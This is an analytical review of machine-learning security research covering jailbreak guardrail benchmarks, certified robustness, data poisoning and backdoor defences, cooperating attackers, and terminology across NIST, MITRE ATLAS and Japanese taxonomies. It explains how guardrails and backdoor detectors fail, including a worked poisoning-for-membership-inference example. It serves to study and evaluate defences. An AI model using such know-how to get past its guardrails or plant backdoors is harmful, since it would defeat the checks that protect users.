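Wang and colleagues judge a guardrail's security by how often attacks still succeed with it in place, and its utility by how well the system still serves people with harmless requests. A guardrail that refuses everything would therefore have perfect security but no utility. They also judge efficiency, which concerns the extra time and computing power the guardrail needs.

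It is hard to combine the share of attacks a guardrail stops and the share of harmless requests it refuses into one score. Suppose a chatbot gets a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreak attempts that would succeed without a guardrail. Guardrail A stops 95% of them and wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests. Guardrail B stops 85% and wrongly refuses 0.5%. A lets through 50 attacks a day and B 150, but A also refuses about 45,000 more harmless requests a day. A company would have to decide how many wrongly refused requests it would accept to prevent one harmful answer, and its choice would probably differ between a homework helper and a chatbot that can order chemicals.

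Efficiency complicates the choice further. Checking every prompt with a second language model may improve detection, but it delays responses for every user, including the vast majority who have no bad intentions. Wang and colleagues therefore study the trade-offs among the three measures, not just attack success.

Wang's group combined nine guardrails with nine attacks on three target models, according to a comparison by Hong and colleagues, which also covers their own study and Xu's:

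| Study | Target models | Attacks | Defences | Judges | Sources of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Xu and colleagues | 10 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Hong and colleagues | 11 | 20 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

Wang's group tested more defences than Xu's, but on fewer models (three). The results are useful for choosing a guardrail for a model similar to one of those three, but are weaker evidence of how the guardrail would perform on other models.

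The comparison also records whether each study kept certain settings the same for every method. By its criteria, no earlier study gave all the attacks the same assistant, the language model that some attackers use to write their prompts. A stronger assistant can make an attack look better even if the method hasn't changed. The criticism of earlier studies is fair, but Hong and colleagues chose the criteria, and only their own study meets all of them.

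### What can distort a guardrail score

Hong and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in October 2025 as *SoK: Taxonomy and Evaluation of Prompt Security in Large Language Models*. According to *PIAtlas*, a 2026 SoK on a related kind of attack, the new title dates from a July 2026 revision. In the revised paper, Hong and colleagues argue that a success rate applies to a combination of model, attack, defence, set of prompts and judge, rather than to an attack or a defence alone, because changing any of these can change the result.

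The tests used 100 harmful requests, each sent as a single message, along with separate harmless tasks. The 11 models, 21 attack settings (including no attack) and 10 defence settings (including no defence) would give 2,310 combinations, but some are impossible because the attack or defence needs access to a model's internals. The published data has 166,200 results for harmful requests, which corresponds to 1,662 combinations.

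One of their findings is that a low attack success rate can be a sign of the model's incompetence. An attacker may disguise a request in a form that the model must decode. If the model can't decode it, it produces nothing harmful, and this counts as a success for safety. The same model might answer the request in an easier disguise.

Defences sometimes lowered the quality of answers to harmless tasks, and some turned safe outputs into harmful ones. An average can hide this. If a guardrail stops ten harmful answers but causes four new ones, the table shows only a drop of six. Hong and colleagues could see these reversals because they tested each request without an attack, with an attack, and with both an attack and a defence.

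Rankings of whole categories were also fragile, since leaving out a single method could reverse one attack category's apparent advantage. A more stable result was that defences on the models whose internals were available were better at suppressing attacks that transform or split a request.

The judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer is harmful, is another source of error. Researchers usually use software because there are thousands of answers to check. The simplest judges look for standard refusal phrases, so they may count a rambling answer with no useful content as a successful attack. Other judges are language models that compare the answer with a description of the forbidden behaviour. When Hong and colleagues gave one such judge the same answers with different descriptions, the measured success rate changed.

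Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *GuidedBench*, based on 37 jailbreak studies published since 2022. They found that the studies' scoring systems lacked criteria for each request, which led to misleading conclusions about how well the attacks worked. Four of the paper's five authors also worked on the guardrail SoK, which used only one judge. Because the same judge scored every guardrail, the ranking may be sounder than the success rates. The ranking would still be wrong if the judge were more lenient towards the kind of answer that one guardrail tends to let through.

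Test size also limits precision. With 100 requests, an observed success rate of 30% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Using the same requests for every method makes comparisons somewhat more precise, but small differences in rank still mean little.

### What each kind of result can support

Suppose a bank uses an image classifier to read handwritten cheques and has a certificate for one image with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1. The bank can rule out every attack that changes each pixel value by at most 0.1, including attacks that nobody has invented. The certificate doesn't cover an extra pen stroke, which changes a few pixels by much more. Researchers have extended certificates to rotations and to patches that cover part of an image, but each type of change needs its own proof. The bank also needs a new certificate for every cheque.

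Certified accuracy on a test set is a statistical estimate of certified accuracy on future inputs. If a verifier certifies 93% of the test digits, it should certify a similar share of future digits, provided they come from the same source, but the proof does not guarantee this.

A robustness proof can also fail to hold for the model as it actually runs, because computers round numbers. Two groups of researchers showed that some supposedly complete verifiers ignored rounding errors and could be made to certify inputs that weren't robust. Li and colleagues list this among the unsolved practical problems.

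A guardrail test covers a more realistic range of attacks, but only samples them. If none of 100 attempts succeeds, the true success rate for attempts of the same kind could still be as high as 3%. The test gives no such limit for other kinds of attack. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* points out that guardrails whose developers used a narrow range of jailbreaks may fail on new ones.

Attackers can also try repeatedly, so a high average score does not make a guardrail secure against a determined person. If a guardrail stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, somebody who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a company may ban the account.

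A limited kind of certificate against jailbreaks exists. Hong and colleagues list a defence called erase-and-check, which removes parts of a prompt and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens (words or word fragments) to the end of a harmful request that the filter recognises, one of the 20 shortened versions is the original request, so the filter is certain to catch it.

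The guarantee requires many more checks when the attacker has more freedom. If the attacker can insert up to three tokens anywhere and the resulting prompt has 100 tokens, there are more than 166,000 versions to check. Each extra check is another chance to block a harmless prompt by mistake. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords the request instead of adding to it. Distance limits also suit text less well than images. Two prompts can have the same meaning and hardly a word in common, so it is hard to state a limit that covers the jailbreaks people write.

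### How fast the results age

A valid certificate applies to one model, one input and one perturbation limit, and a new attack can't invalidate it. For the same model, better verifiers can only raise certified accuracy. By contrast, as new jailbreaks are found, the share of requests that at least one known jailbreak can get past a given guardrail can only grow.

Rankings of certified methods go out of date. The leaderboard by Li and colleagues was nine months old when they presented the paper in May 2023, and *CTBench* later changed the figures for older methods. But developers can still use the paper's account of which methods suit which size of network, because much of it rests on theorems about how much computation the proofs need and how tight they are. An annual competition for verifiers also provides newer comparisons of the tools.

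The guardrail results go out of date sooner. Wang and colleagues posted a first version in June 2025, eleven months before the May 2026 symposium. Meanwhile, developers released new models and attackers had time to study the guardrails. Companies can also update a hosted model or filter without changing its name, and then nobody can repeat the original test exactly.

Hong and colleagues reduced part of this problem by publishing the models' outputs along with the scores, so if someone builds a better judge, researchers can rescore the old outputs without rerunning the models. They would still need new runs to evaluate a new model. Some scores may get worse even without new attacks, because a more capable successor may decode and answer a disguised request that a 2025 model couldn't decode.

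## Poisoning, and attacks that strengthen one another

SoKs have covered evasion, privacy attacks and jailbreaks, but no title on the public list in *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge*, which runs to 2025, mentions poisoning or backdoors. Eight SoKs on the July 2026 programme of the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy (2026) cover subjects such as humanoid robots, software supply chains and self-driving car sensors, but none covers poisoning.

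Other overviews of poisoning were available. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses NIST's taxonomy and recent surveys to organise the attacks. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) refers readers to three surveys, including one by Antonio Cinà and colleagues. The 2018 SoK had earlier included a short section on poisoning.

### Poisoning in the 2018 SoK

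Papernot and colleagues found that almost all research on poisoning was about classifiers. They sorted attackers by what each could change, and some could change only the labels. Biggio and colleagues had shown that such an attacker could degrade a two-class classifier by randomly flipping about 40% of the labels. Flipping the labels of the records that the model classified most confidently first reduced the share needed to 30%. Searching for labels to flip was slow because the attacker had to train a new model to see the effect of each candidate.

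Other attackers could change the inputs too. One attack targeted a detector that kept learning while in use and flagged any traffic too far from the recent average. The attacker kept submitting points that gradually shifted the average in the desired direction.

They also reported a theoretical limit from Michael Kearns and Ming Li. Suppose an attacker controls each training record with probability β. A learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε only if

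β ≤ ε/(1 + ε).

For an error rate of 10%, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

A malware classifier shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a single file makes up 10% of everything users submit, and the developer has to learn from the training data whether it is malicious. Of 1,100 training records, 1,000 are honest, and 100 of those are copies of this file with the correct label, "malicious". The attacker controls the other 100 records and fills them with the same file labelled "benign". The developer now has 100 copies with each label and can only guess. A wrong guess means an error rate of 10%, and the attacker needed 9.1% of the records (100 of 1,100) to cause it. More data or computing power wouldn't help, because the labels would still be evenly split.

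The limit assumes that the attacker can choose both the inputs and the labels of the poisoned records, and that the developer has no trusted data to check them against. It applies to guarantees that must hold for every distribution of inputs, so a particular classifier may withstand much more poisoning, as the 40% of random flips suggests. But keeping the poisoned share below 9.1% doesn't ensure an error rate of 10%, because the formula's condition is necessary, not sufficient.

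### Surveys and a critique of federated learning

In *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (*ACM Computing Surveys*, 2023), Cinà and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on poisoning and complained that many attacks relied on unrealistic threat models or needed too much computation to work on large models. A later survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), gives the example of an attacker with modest knowledge who manipulates a recommender system through users' interactions with items, without access to the algorithm.

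Virat Shejwalkar and colleagues made a sharper criticism in *Back to the Drawing Board*, an ordinary research paper presented at Oakland in 2022. They classified the possible poisoning attacks on federated learning and tested attacks that aim to lower the model's overall accuracy. Earlier researchers had often assumed that the attacker controlled a large share of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that the share would be well under 1% in a deployed system. In a network of ten million phones, even 1% would mean taking over 100,000 of them. With realistic shares, simple defences with little overhead made federated learning highly robust to the attacks they tested. These results don't settle whether it is robust to backdoors, because an attacker who plants one doesn't want to lower overall accuracy.

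### How researchers test backdoor defences

There are SoK papers on backdoors, though not on the public list. Gorka Abad and colleagues posted one about triggers in 2023. A second, *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), by Abad, Krček and colleagues, examines how researchers test defences against backdoors. It covers 183 papers, nearly all from nine leading security and machine learning conferences.

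Researchers had tested over 73% of the defences on the small images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. The newest of the five most-used attacks dated from 2021. Most of the tests let the attacker change labels, which Severi and colleagues had argued was unrealistic for a security company. Only nine papers reported how stealthy the attacks were.

About 58% of the defence papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% of those at security conferences and 55% of those at machine learning conferences). Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers almost never test defences against one. Their own count contradicts this, unless many of the papers only discussed such an attacker without testing against one.

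The most common poisoning rates in these papers were 1% and 5%, well below Kearns and Li's 9.1% limit. These rates are consistent with the limit because it concerns average error, and a backdoored model makes few extra errors on ordinary inputs. A model could have 1% of its training data poisoned, meet a 10% error target and still produce the attacker's chosen output every time the trigger appears.

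Abad and colleagues also tested 16 defences against five attacks, using three datasets and four network designs. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time. The table shows a leading defence for each dataset. Attack success is how often the backdoor works on inputs that contain the trigger.

| Dataset | Defence | Accuracy on clean inputs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
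| MNIST | PDB | About 99% | Under 10% |
| CIFAR-100 (convolutional networks) | NAD | Mid-60s to mid-70s | About 25% |
| ImageNet | Metasift | 66% to 80% | 1% or less |

No defence did well on all three datasets. On ImageNet, every defence except Metasift either left the backdoor working or ruined the model. On CIFAR-100, Metasift stopped Narcissus, an attack that leaves labels unchanged, only by cutting the model's accuracy to below 10%. Even BadNets, a simple attack from 2017, succeeded 93.8% of the time against one defence.

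Some of the failures may be due to the settings, since the inventors probably tuned most of these defences on small images. But anyone who used one without retuning it would have the same problem. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues raised a similar doubt about tools that check released language models for backdoors. The tools were accurate on standard benchmarks, but their success depended heavily on how intensively the attacker had trained the model on poisoned data.

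### Why the list has no SoK on poisoning

A shortage of papers could explain the gap in the early years, because an SoK needs an established literature. Abad and colleagues counted only seven papers on backdoor defences at the nine conferences before 2021. By the end of 2023 there were 97, so a shortage no longer explains the gap.

Existing surveys are a more plausible obstacle than the papers' venues. Oakland requires SoK papers to offer a new viewpoint or taxonomy, which is harder after Cinà and colleagues' review and NIST's taxonomy. Venues may matter too, since 133 of the 181 papers in those counts appeared at machine learning conferences, which have no SoK track. But much of the research on adversarial examples also appeared at those conferences, and SoK papers covered it anyway.

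The gap could also be partly chance. If each of the 11 papers on the list that are clearly about attacks had a one in six chance of being about poisoning, there would be no poisoning papers about 13% of the time. Some related work also goes by other names. For example, a model's owner can plant a backdoor in it as a watermark to recognise stolen copies, and the list includes an SoK on watermarks. Chance and the existing surveys seem enough to explain the gap, though programme committees may also have rejected SoKs on poisoning that nobody else knows about.

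### Defences that make other attacks easier

Two SoKs cover poisoning alongside other risks. Papernot had asked in 2018 how defending against one attack affects a model's resistance to another. In *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2024) tried to predict such side effects and proposed that most come from overfitting and memorisation.

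They measured overfitting by the gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on test data. A single record's memorisation score is the probability that the model gives the record's label when the record is in the training set, minus the probability when it isn't. If these are 95% and 20%, the score is 0.75.

Their method has four steps:

1. List factors that influence overfitting or memorisation, such as the size of the training set, the number of rare records (the "tail") and how differently the model treats members and non-members.
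2. Use earlier papers to record whether each defence goes with more or less of each factor, and whether each attack gets easier or harder as the factor increases.
3. Find the factors that a defence and an attack have in common. If the defence increases a factor that helps the attack, predict that the attack will get easier. If it reduces that factor, predict the opposite.
4. If the factors disagree, choose the dominant one by expert judgement, then run an experiment.

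The method's predictions depend heavily on expert judgement. In the paper's table, adversarial training and membership inference have six factors in common. Four suggest that adversarial training makes membership inference harder, and two suggest the opposite. Experiments had found that it makes membership inference easier, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer. The method gets the right answer if the expert decides that the difference between members and non-members matters most. But the table's entry for that factor comes from a paper that had also measured the increase in membership inference, so matching the experiments is weak evidence that the method can predict anything new.

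Seven defences and eight risks make 56 pairs, and earlier researchers had not explored 14 of them. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan tested two of the 14, which they chose because they already had convenient code. Both tests used US census records.

They predicted that training a model to treat groups equally would make it harder to reconstruct its inputs, but only if each record had few attributes. As predicted, the reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95 with ten attributes and hardly changed with 20 or 30.

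They also predicted that publishing explanations of a model's decisions would make property inference easier. In the test, an attacker who saw only the explanations tried to tell whether women made up 50% or 10% of the training data. With one explanation method, the attacker was right 81% of the time when the model used 15 attributes, but only 50% of the time when it used 35, no better than guessing. The explanations leaked information in the 15-attribute case, but the model's ordinary predictions may leak the same information. The test didn't measure whether having the explanations as well would make the attacker more accurate.

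The method does worst on poisoning. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan list 11 pairs that it can't settle, and five of them involve poisoning. One of the five is poisoning combined with adversarial training, which Papernot had asked about. Their table links poisoning to only two factors, tail length and model size, and they consider neither dominant. Experimental results are also unclear. For example, some researchers reported that differential privacy made models more resistant to poisoning, but others traced the improvement to training settings.

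### Attackers who help one another

In their June 2026 SoK, Duddu, He and colleagues adapted the method to attackers who cooperate. In their example, an attacker queries a model many times to find one adversarial example and usually discards the other answers. A second attacker could use those answers to copy the model, so the two could share the cost of the queries.

The SoK distinguishes two kinds of cooperation between attackers. In the first, an attacker who poisons the training data can make the finished model more vulnerable to another attacker. The SoK keeps three factors from the earlier work for this kind: tail length, differences in how the model treats different datasets, and differences in how it treats groups of people. In the second, an attacker who targets the finished model can pass on what the attack reveals. The factors for this kind are the quality of the second attacker's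 data, its similarity to the training data, and how closely the attacker's substitute model matches the target's behaviour and architecture.

Poisoning can help membership inference. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict diabetes, and an attacker wants to know whether a certain diabetic patient's record is in the training set. Without poisoning, if many similar patients are diabetic, the model may give this patient a 90% chance of diabetes whether or not it was trained on the record, so the prediction reveals little about membership.

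The attacker therefore adds five copies of the record with the wrong label, "healthy". If the real record is absent, all five labels are "healthy", and a model that fits its training data closely will estimate the chance of diabetes as near zero. If the real record is present, one of the six labels is "diabetic", and the model will estimate the chance as near 17%. A second attacker can now query the model to tell whether the real record is in the training data.

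In the SoK's table, poisoning increases both tail length and the difference between members and non-members, and an increase in either makes membership inference easier. The method therefore predicts that a poisoning attacker and a membership inference attacker can usefully cooperate, and the SoK lists five earlier papers that report this effect. One of those papers is also the source of an entry in the table, as was the case with adversarial training.

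A privacy test on clean data could miss this risk, but differential privacy limits it. In the differential privacy game, the attacker chooses all but one of the training records, so the guarantee covers an attacker who poisons the data.

### The five predictions

Duddu, He and colleagues tested five combinations that they had not found in earlier papers. CelebA and UTKFace are collections of face photographs.

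| First attack | Second attack | Predicted effect on the second attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Model extraction | Weaker | The copy's agreement with the target fell from 89.6% to 84.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.6% to 40.1% on CIFAR-100 |
| Model extraction | Property inference | Stronger | Accuracy rose from 70% to at least 98% on CelebA and from 55% to at least 91% on UTKFace |
| Reconstruction | Membership inference | Stronger | The true positive rate rose from 1.5% to 3.5% on one dataset and from 2.5% to 2.8% on the other |
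| Reconstruction | Attribute inference | Stronger | AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.74 on CelebA and from 0.63 to 0.67 on UTKFace |
| Reconstruction | Property inference | Stronger | Accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on CelebA and from 60% to 75% on UTKFace |

All five results went in the predicted direction, but some are more convincing than others. The clearest gain came from model extraction. An attacker trying to tell whether a group made up 45% or 55% of the training photographs did much better with substitute models copied from the target than with independently trained ones.

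The gain for membership inference was much smaller. On the second dataset, at a false positive rate of 0.01, the attack found about 28 of the 1,000 members tested instead of 25. Both gains shrank when the attacker replaced 75% of the data with reconstructed records instead of 50%. The researchers suspected that errors in the reconstructions had begun to add up.

The poisoning test is hard to interpret because poisoning also damaged the target. In the results above, for 25,000 queries and the lowest poisoning rate, the target's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 78.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.2% to 33.7% on CIFAR-100. The copies were slightly more accurate than the damaged targets, so their low accuracy doesn't show that extraction failed. The lower agreement is better evidence, but a damaged model may be harder to imitate for reasons unrelated to tail length. The poisoning rates are also uncertain,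 since they are 0.05% to 0.2% in the text but 5% to 20% in the table of results.

In the three reconstruction tests, the first attacker could see the model's gradients, as a server might in federated learning. Du and colleagues found that reconstruction from gradients often fails under realistic conditions. The tests therefore measure what the second attacker gains if the first succeeds, but not how often the first would succeed. Cooperation may also be unnecessary, since a white-box attacker, for example, does not need another attacker's copy of the model.

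### How much a table of correlations can predict

The SoK's tables cover 37 pairs of attacks, and the method predicts that the first attack will help the second in 36 of them. Anyone who assumed that more information always helps an attacker would have made the same four positive predictions. The only negative prediction is a better test of the method, but its experiment is the one whose results are confounded by damage to the target.

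The tables also contain an inconsistency. Duddu, He and colleagues predict that attribute inference helps property inference because it reveals the distribution of the training data. But their table of factors has no entry linking knowledge of that distribution to success at property inference, so by their own rules they should have drawn no conclusion about this pair.

More generally, if one quantity correlates with a second, and the second with a third, the first need not correlate with the third. Suppose tail length has a correlation of 0.6 with both the amount of poisoning and the success of some other attack. The correlation between poisoning and that attack's success could still be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. It is guaranteed to be positive only if the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1. The tables record the direction of each correlation but not its size, so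 a reader can't check this. An arrow also can't represent an effect that grows and then shrinks, as the effect on membership inference did.

Duddu, He and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a heuristic based on correlations, and that five experiments don't establish how well it works in general. A harder test would use randomly chosen pairs and include more pairs that the method predicts will fail.

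For now, the tables are more useful for choosing experiments than for replacing them. Of the 30 ways to combine two attacks on a finished model, earlier papers covered 12 and the new experiments four, which leaves 14 to try. An auditor who has measured membership inference only on a model trained on clean data could repeat the test on one trained with a few added mislabelled copies of the records at risk.

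## Whether the papers created a shared vocabulary

Researchers in both communities now write about evasion, poisoning and membership inference, and so share some of the unified lexicon that Papernot and colleagues found missing in 2018. It is hard to tell how much credit, if any, the SoKs deserve for this, because other researchers had read many of the same earlier papers that the SoKs drew on.

A reasonable test of influence is whether a term first appeared in an SoK or, if not, whether it spread after an SoK used it and later papers cited the SoK for it. Similar wording isn't enough. Papernot and colleagues built their threat model on earlier work by Marco Barreno and colleagues (2006), Ling Huang and colleagues (2011), and Papernot and others (2016), so the structure of a later, similar taxonomy could have come from any of these. Citation totals aren't enough either, because an author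 can cite an SoK as background without adopting its terms.

### Six common terms

| Term | Earlier source | Treatment in the 2018 SoK |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The title of Biggio and colleagues' 2013 paper | Not one of its categories |
| Poisoning | The title of a 2009 paper by Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues | Credited to Barreno's group |
| Adversarial example | Szegedy and colleagues | Credited to Szegedy's group |
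| White-box and black-box | Software testing | Defined again for machine learning |
| Membership inference | Shokri and colleagues, October 2016 | Credited to Shokri's group |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability | General computer security | Credited to a textbook, with privacy added |

None of the six terms first appeared in an SoK. Barreno's group had called attacks on training "causative" and attacks on the finished model "exploratory". Papernot and colleagues kept "exploratory" but called attacks on training "poisoning", as several researchers already did.

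The SoK sorted evasion attacks by whether the attacker wanted any wrong label ("simple misclassification") or a chosen one ("source-target misclassification"). The second term came from Papernot's 2016 paper, and the SoK noted that other researchers called the same thing a targeted attack. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025), a review of how developers document their models, uses "targeted" and "untargeted". The NIST taxonomy has "evasion" in its index. These later works used alternatives to the SoK's terms.

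Privacy was not a new addition to the traditional properties either. Huang's group had listed it next to integrity and availability in 2011.

### Terms that did come from SoKs

SoK authors have introduced a few terms. Papernot and colleagues called attacks that tamper with the learning algorithm itself "logic corruption", but the writers of official taxonomies did not adopt the term. NIST's taxonomy describes such an attacker as having "source code control", and the Japanese taxonomy classifies the attack as a form of "model poisoning".

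Abdullah and colleagues' 2021 SoK on speech recognition described a "no-box" attacker, who doesn't even know what task the system performs. The term also appears in the title of *AlphaDog*, a 2025 paper on hiding content in the transparency channel of images. But other researchers have used "no-box" for an attacker who knows the task but can't query the model. Because the term has two meanings, its use elsewhere is poor evidence that anyone took it from the SoK.

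Duddu, He and colleagues distinguish "train-test collusion" from "test-time collusion". Their paper is only six months old, so it is too early to say whether anyone else will use these terms.

The rules of the format help explain why there are so few examples. Conferences want SoKs about established areas, and by the time an area is established, its main attacks already have names. SoK authors get no credit for names they reuse, but renaming the attacks makes the literature harder to search.

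SoKs have been more successful at establishing shared definitions than shared names. Salem and colleagues didn't invent the names of the privacy attacks, but at least one later paper on language models explicitly builds on the games they used to define them, so the definitions, if not the names, pass the second part of the test. Each citation still has to be checked, because a paper can cite an SoK without adopting its vocabulary. Duddu, He and colleagues, for example, credit Salem's SoK with relating several privacy risks to one another, but take their own list of attacks from another source.

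That list comes from the 2024 SoK by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, which Duddu, He and colleagues cite as their source. This is the clearest case of one SoK supplying another paper's terms, but Duddu and Asokan co-wrote both, so it doesn't show that the terms spread beyond one research group.

### The NIST taxonomy

Official taxonomies matter more than most academic overviews because other organisations copy them. Vassilev and colleagues published the first edition of NIST's taxonomy in 2024, although its report number ends in 2023. In the 2025 edition, they say they want it to inform other standards and practice guides. It includes a numbered index of attacks, in which evasion is NISTAML.022, and a glossary for non-experts.

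The stated goal of the classification was a standard terminology that unifies existing work. Here, Vassilev and colleagues cite two earlier frameworks, neither of which is an SoK: Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns*, and one by Octavian Suciu and colleagues that classifies the attackers who fall between white-box and black-box.

NIST's scheme resembles the 2018 SoK's in that both classify attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities. Biggio and Roli's scheme does too, so the resemblance doesn't establish where NIST got its scheme. The points on which the SoK differs from other papers are more informative, because NIST had to choose between them.

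The papers differ on where to draw the line between confidentiality and privacy. The SoK treated model theft mainly as a breach of confidentiality, but Vassilev and colleagues put it under "privacy compromise". They acknowledge that "confidentiality" is the more usual word in cybersecurity, but say that researchers on adversarial machine learning have tended to use "privacy" for both. If they are right, the SoK's distinction did not become common usage in that field.

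The papers also differ in how they classify poisoning that worsens a model's overall performance. In 2012 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov published an attack that adds training points chosen to increase a classifier's errors. Papernot and colleagues discuss it under attacks on integrity, while Vassilev and colleagues cite it as an example of an attack on availability. Both choices are defensible, because wrong answers are an integrity problem and enough of them make the model unusable. But a reader who counted availability attacks in the two documents would get different totals from the same literature.

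The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues also adds a category for generative models that the traditional scheme lacks. In a "misuse violation", a user gets around the restrictions a developer has placed on the model. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot may get exactly the output they asked for, without delay and without learning any private information, so none of the three older properties describes the harm well.

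Vocabulary may also have spread through personal connections. Alina Oprea, one of the NIST authors, also co-wrote *Wild Patterns Reloaded* with Biggio and Roli. Hyrum Anderson, another NIST author, wrote a 2023 paper on the gap between research and practice with Giovanni Apruzzese, who led that year's SoK on network intrusion detection. These connections make influence possible in both traditions, but only the link to Biggio and Roli also appears in NIST's account of its sources.

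Nicolas Papernot, a programme co-chair of the 2027 Oakland symposium, is probably the SoK author best placed to influence the field. A programme chair can affect which topics the call for papers mentions and who reviews the submissions. It would be hard to separate that influence from the influence of a paper Papernot co-wrote about a decade earlier.

### MITRE ATLAS and the Japanese guide

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, started ATLAS in 2021 as a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. Its structure comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, which divides them into tactics (what attackers are trying to achieve) and techniques (how they do it). The technique names in ATLAS, though, are mostly familiar words from research papers, rewritten as things an attacker does.

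Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, matched their own list of attacks to NIST's and MITRE's. The three work for Japan's AI Safety Institute, and their paper extends a guide that the institute first published in March 2025. These are some of the matches:

| Kiribuchi and colleagues | NIST | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Evasion; black-box evasion | Evade ML Model; Erode ML Model Integrity; Craft Adversarial Data |
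| Model extraction | Model extraction | Extract ML Model |
| Membership inference | Membership inference | Infer Training Data Membership |
| Model inversion | Reconstruction | Invert ML Model |
| Energy-latency (inputs that waste computing power) | Energy-latency | Cost Harvesting; Craft Adversarial Data |

The papers use much the same basic terms but divide attacks into different categories. Kiribuchi and colleagues have one entry for data poisoning where NIST's index has five, and one for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides or types instructions that a language model then follows, where NIST has six. They complain that NIST describes some identical attacks more than once because it classifies them by the attacker's objective. Model poisoning, for instance, has three index numbers. Their own list classifies attacks by technique, which avoids the repetition, but readers must work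 out separately what harm each technique does.

Kiribuchi and colleagues say that the sources NIST cites "played a substantial role" in their analysis, so part of the Japanese vocabulary came through NIST. They also discuss ten academic surveys, four mainly about predictive models and six about generative ones, but none of these is an SoK. Kiribuchi and colleagues cite neither Papernot's SoK nor Salem's.

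The second edition of the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) is a better test, because the institute searched for new material in places that publish SoKs. Its staff reviewed papers from the 2025 meetings of four security conferences, including Oakland and USENIX Security, and added 64 of them to the guide. That year's USENIX Security had two SoKs on gradient inversion, and the guide cites neither. The institute wanted papers that present attacks, so it was unlikely to choose an SoK that re-tests old ones, and the omission was probably not a judgement on the quality of the two SoKs.

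The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide does cite people who write SoKs, but for their other work. It cites at least four research papers that Papernot co-wrote, including the one on attacking a model through a substitute, and three that Ahmed Salem co-wrote. It takes the terms "adversarial example" and "membership inference" directly from the original papers by Szegedy's and Shokri's groups, which are easy to find and cite without going through an SoK.

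The guide also shows how quickly an official vocabulary can change. Between March 2025 and April 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute broadened and renamed three of its eleven types of attack in response to new attack papers. For example, "Rowhammer", a way of corrupting a computer's memory by repeatedly reading nearby memory, became "side-channel". "Adversarial fine-tuning" became "post-training model manipulation" because researchers had shown that attackers could also remove safeguards by other means, such as a model's unlearning function.

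### The same word for different attackers

The strongest evidence against a shared vocabulary is "white-box", which almost every paper on attacks uses. For Papernot and colleagues, a white-box attacker has "some information about the model or its original training data". For Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, and everyone between that and the black-box attacker is grey-box. Applied to the same four attackers, the two definitions give these labels:

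| What the attacker knows | 2018 SoK | NIST, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but can send queries | Black-box | Black-box |
| The architecture, but not the parameters | White-box | Grey-box |
| The architecture and parameters, but not the training data | White-box | Grey-box |
| All of these | White-box | White-box |

The third row matters most because its attacker can compute exact gradients and ranks highest at test time in the 2018 SoK, yet is only grey-box under NIST's definition. If a company reports that its malware classifier resists grey-box attacks, a customer can't tell whether the company tested it against an attacker who had the whole model or one who had guessed the type of network.

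SoKs also differ in how they use "white-box". Abdullah and colleagues reserved the term for full knowledge of a speech system, which is closer to NIST's meaning than to the 2018 SoK's. Appel likewise reserves it for full access to information. So far as these documents show, a stricter definition replaced the one in the first SoK on the subject.

The meaning of "adaptive" is even less settled. Papernot and colleagues warned that adversarial training is weak against "adaptive adversaries", but their example was Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiment, which only used a different attack method from the one used in training. An attacker could do that by accident, without the knowledge of the defence that "adaptive" usually implies. Vassilev and colleagues say that their definition of white-box attacks covers adaptive ones, in which researchers keep track of what the attacker knows about the defences.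 That fits poorly with someone who reads on a company's website that its chatbot has a certain filter and then designs prompts to get past it, because this attacker is adaptive in the usual sense but can only send queries.

"Adaptive" has a further meaning in work on jailbreaks. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues put "simple adaptive attacks" in the title of a 2024 paper about leading language models, and by "adaptive" they meant that the attacker tailors the prompts to each model. A claim that a defence survived "adaptive attacks" could therefore refer to any of several tests, some much harder than others.

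The meaning of "exploratory" has changed. Papernot and colleagues used it for any attack that leaves the trained model unchanged, including evasion. Appel uses it only for attacks that extract information, and puts evasion in the opposite category, "exploitative" attacks.

### Different words for the same thing

Some concepts have several names. Papernot and colleagues call the period after training "inference", Vassilev and colleagues call it "deployment", and the Japan AI Safety Institute calls it "operation". Duddu, He and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "test-time" instead of "inference-time", probably because "inference" also appears in the names of membership inference and several other attacks. This makes it easy to confuse "inference attack" with "inference-time attack", and evasion is an inference-time attack but not an inference attack.

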